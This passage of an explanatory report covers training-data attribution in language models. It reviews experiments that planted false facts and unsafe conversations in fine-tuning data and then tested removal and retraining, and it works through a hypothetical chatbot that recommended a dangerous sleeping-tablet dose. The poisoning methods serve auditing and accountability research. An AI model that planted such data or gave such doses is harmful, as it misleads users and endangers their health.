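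A direct test of an attribution method is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in the training data of three language models, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada as the home of a cheese. They selected questions that a model answered with the planted falsehood in all five attempts, removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered name, and retrained.

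With Llama 3.1 8B, the planted answers fell to 1 percent when a method that compares the direction of gradients chose the examples to remove. They fell to 27 percent with BM25, a keyword search, and to 33 percent with a method that also counts the gradients' length. These differences suggest that some methods find more influential examples than others. The total fall is harder to interpret because the results include no model retrained with nothing removed. Some answers chosen because one model gave them disappear in the next model even without any removal, as the 86 percent in Yu and colleagues' test shows.

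In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of test questions for which Llama 3.1 8B's answer received the most unsafe grade.

| Training data | XSTest questions | JailbreakBench questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With all the unsafe examples | 86 | 60 |
| Without the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient method | 72 | 55 |
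| Without the 30 examples most similar in the model's internal activity | 80 | 74 |
| With no unsafe examples | 62 | 56 |

On the first set of questions, removing 30 examples had much of the effect of removing them all. The 74 in the last column is strange because the model became less safe after the researchers removed what must have been mostly unsafe conversations, given that the similarity method had separated unsafe from harmless examples almost perfectly on that set. Training noise is a likely explanation, since the averages cover repeated answers from each model, not repeated training runs.

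Jiao and colleagues also found that detection got much worse when they started from the model's own unsafe answers instead of prepared examples of unsafe answers. On JailbreakBench with a smaller model, the score for LESS fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.002, no better than a random ranking. This problem matters more for investigating an accident, because an investigator usually has only the model's own answer to start from.

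Yu and colleagues did retrain a model with nothing removed. For their 50 facts, they used each method to select 11,522 training examples to remove, less than 1 percent of the data. Annotators had marked the same number of examples as stating one of the facts.

| Examples removed | Share of each fact's marked examples removed | Drop in correct answers (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the marked examples | 100% | 9 |
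| Chosen by keyword search | 76% | 15 |
| Chosen by TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 |
| Chosen by TRAK, revised | 24% | 40 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, revised | 28% | 46 |

In the revision, Yu and colleagues remove a factor of 1 − p from each token's gradient, where p is the probability that the model gives the token. Because of this factor, the standard loss gives text that the model has learned thoroughly almost no credit for its effect on the model. For EK-FAC, they also score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens.

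The drop from 86 to about 40 percent is good evidence that the removed examples mattered. Pooled over the facts and runs, it implies a PN between about 0.53 and 0.70 for the removed set, but that range applies to thousands of examples together. The best-ranked examples also included some that taught the model how to answer a type of question, and removing them lowered results on other facts of the same type by about 14 points. The documents that influenced the pharmacy's chatbot might likewise have taught it to give a number whenever somebody asks about a dose, and might never mention sleeping tablets.

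### Fifty copies of the same advice

Removing every example marked as stating the facts lowered the score by only 9 points, so the model had evidently learned much of what it needed from other text. This is usually the case with internet text, where the same claim appears on many pages.

Suppose 50 pages recommend four sleeping tablets after wine, and any ten of them are enough to teach the chatbot that dose. Removing one page, or even 40, would not change the chatbot's answer, but removing all 50 would. PN is therefore 0 for each page, as it was for the two instructions that were each enough for the harm, and the owner of each page could truthfully say that the page made no difference.

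Adding up the scores of single examples does not fix this. Tailor and colleagues note that the sums ignore how examples interact, and that a list of the highest-scoring examples can fill up with near-duplicates. They score a whole set at once, by how much removing the set increases a simplified version of the model's uncertainty about the answer. For example, if the training data contains 50 equally noisy statements of one fact, each as informative as everything the model has learned about that fact from other sources, removing one statement loses 0.01 units of information on their measure. The 50 separate losses add up to 0.5, but removing all 50 statements together loses 1.97.

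Redundancy also makes the relevant documents harder to find. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented programming functions, so it could have learned the facts only from their documents. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 88 percent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 7 percent of its 50 highest-ranked documents were right. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. One likely reason is that a model trained on 50 documents stating a fact predicts that fact confidently, which shrinks the standard gradient of each document. With the revised scoring, EK-FAC found nearly all the right documents.

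The company therefore has to ask about groups of pages and decide whether a group is one website, every page with the same sentence, or every page that gives the dangerous dose in any wording. A wider group is more likely to be a but-for cause, but the company learns less from it about any one author's part in the harm.

### When the model's answers become training data

Everything so far assumes that removing one document leaves the others unchanged. This may not hold in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot answers questions, people or programs score the answers, and the company adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted chatbot then gives different answers, which become the next training data, so removing one early answer or score can change all the data that follow.

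Suppose a user gave the chatbot a high score for stating a dose without warnings. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two effects of that score. In both, the user still gives the score, but the chatbot doesn't learn from it. For the fixed-log effect, the chatbot then trains on the rest of the actual log. For the full effect, the changed chatbot collects new data, and the result is averaged over what could happen next. The full effect is not a counterfactual for one run in Pearl's sense, because the randomness after the score is drawn again rather than reused from the actual run.

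Rege proves that the full effect equals the average fixed-log effect plus a correction for how the data the chatbot collects would change. We cannot get this correction from the fixed-log calculations, even if we know the probability of every possible future log and the final chatbot each would produce. For example, two companies could each have a nurse as their next user half the time. At the first, this would also have been true without the high score. At the second, a program chooses users according to the chatbot's current weights, and without the score the next user would have been a nurse 90 percent of the time. The score therefore had different effects at the two companies, even though their logs look the same.

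Logs are enough if the changed chatbot can affect the future only through its answers, and if the company knows the training rule and the probability of each answer. The original chatbot must also have been able to give every answer that the changed one would give. We can then reweight the logs. Suppose the chatbot named a dose in the next session with probability 0.5, and would have done so with probability 0.4 if it had not learned from the score. Logs in which it named a dose get a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the others get 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If training without the score on the first kind of log leads to a final harm rate of 10 percent, and on the second kind to 2 percent, the weighted average is 5.2 percent. Without reweighting, it would be 6 percent.

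The method still works when users react to what the chatbot wrote, because the log contains what it wrote. The method fails if the chatbot's weights influence later questions or scores in some unknown way, as at the second company.

Rege's result also concerns the probabilities of all possible logs, while a company normally trains once and has only one log. The weights become unstable over a long training run because a thousand ratios of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004.

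Ignoring the correction can reverse the conclusion. Rege proves that in a game with two options and two rounds, an event can look harmful on the fixed log even though learning from it improves the final result. A bad outcome may lead the learner to choose the better option in the next round, and the fixed log does not include that benefit. The effect estimated from the fixed log is close to the effect with adapting data when the learning rate is small and the learner keeps trying both options. An intermediate method lets the data adapt for a limited number of rounds and then freezes them, and a limit on its error can be calculated.

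### What training records could support

The simplest useful record is a complete list of the training data. If neither the forum post nor any copy of it is on the list, the post cannot have contributed to the answer through training, but finding it there does not by itself show that it affected the answer.

Saved intermediate versions of the model can narrow the question. If a version from before the first batch containing the post already gives "four" a high probability in the customer's context, the post did not introduce the behaviour. Later training might still have removed the behaviour if the post had been absent.

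An exact answer is most realistic when the suspected document entered during fine-tuning, a short final stage of training on a smaller set of examples. In Jiao and colleagues' safety experiments, fine-tuning took about 4 hours of graphics-processor time for a model with one billion parameters and 24 hours for one with eight billion. A company that kept the weights from before fine-tuning, the batches, the seeds and the software could proceed as follows:

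1. Repeat the fine-tuning with nothing removed, and check that it reproduces the deployed weights exactly.
2. Repeat it with the document's places left empty.
3. Run the customer's context through both models with the stored sampling noise.

If the first step succeeds and the two answers differ, the document was a but-for cause of the harmful answer under the empty-place rule. If the first step fails, the company can fine-tune many models with and without the document and calculate bounds on PN. If people or programs scored the chatbot's answers during fine-tuning, the second step gives only the fixed-log effect.

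For documents from the main training stage, influence estimates can identify those that may have affected the answer. The company could test the most likely groups by retraining smaller models, but the results might not hold for the large one. The pharmacy can't do either, because it only rents the model.
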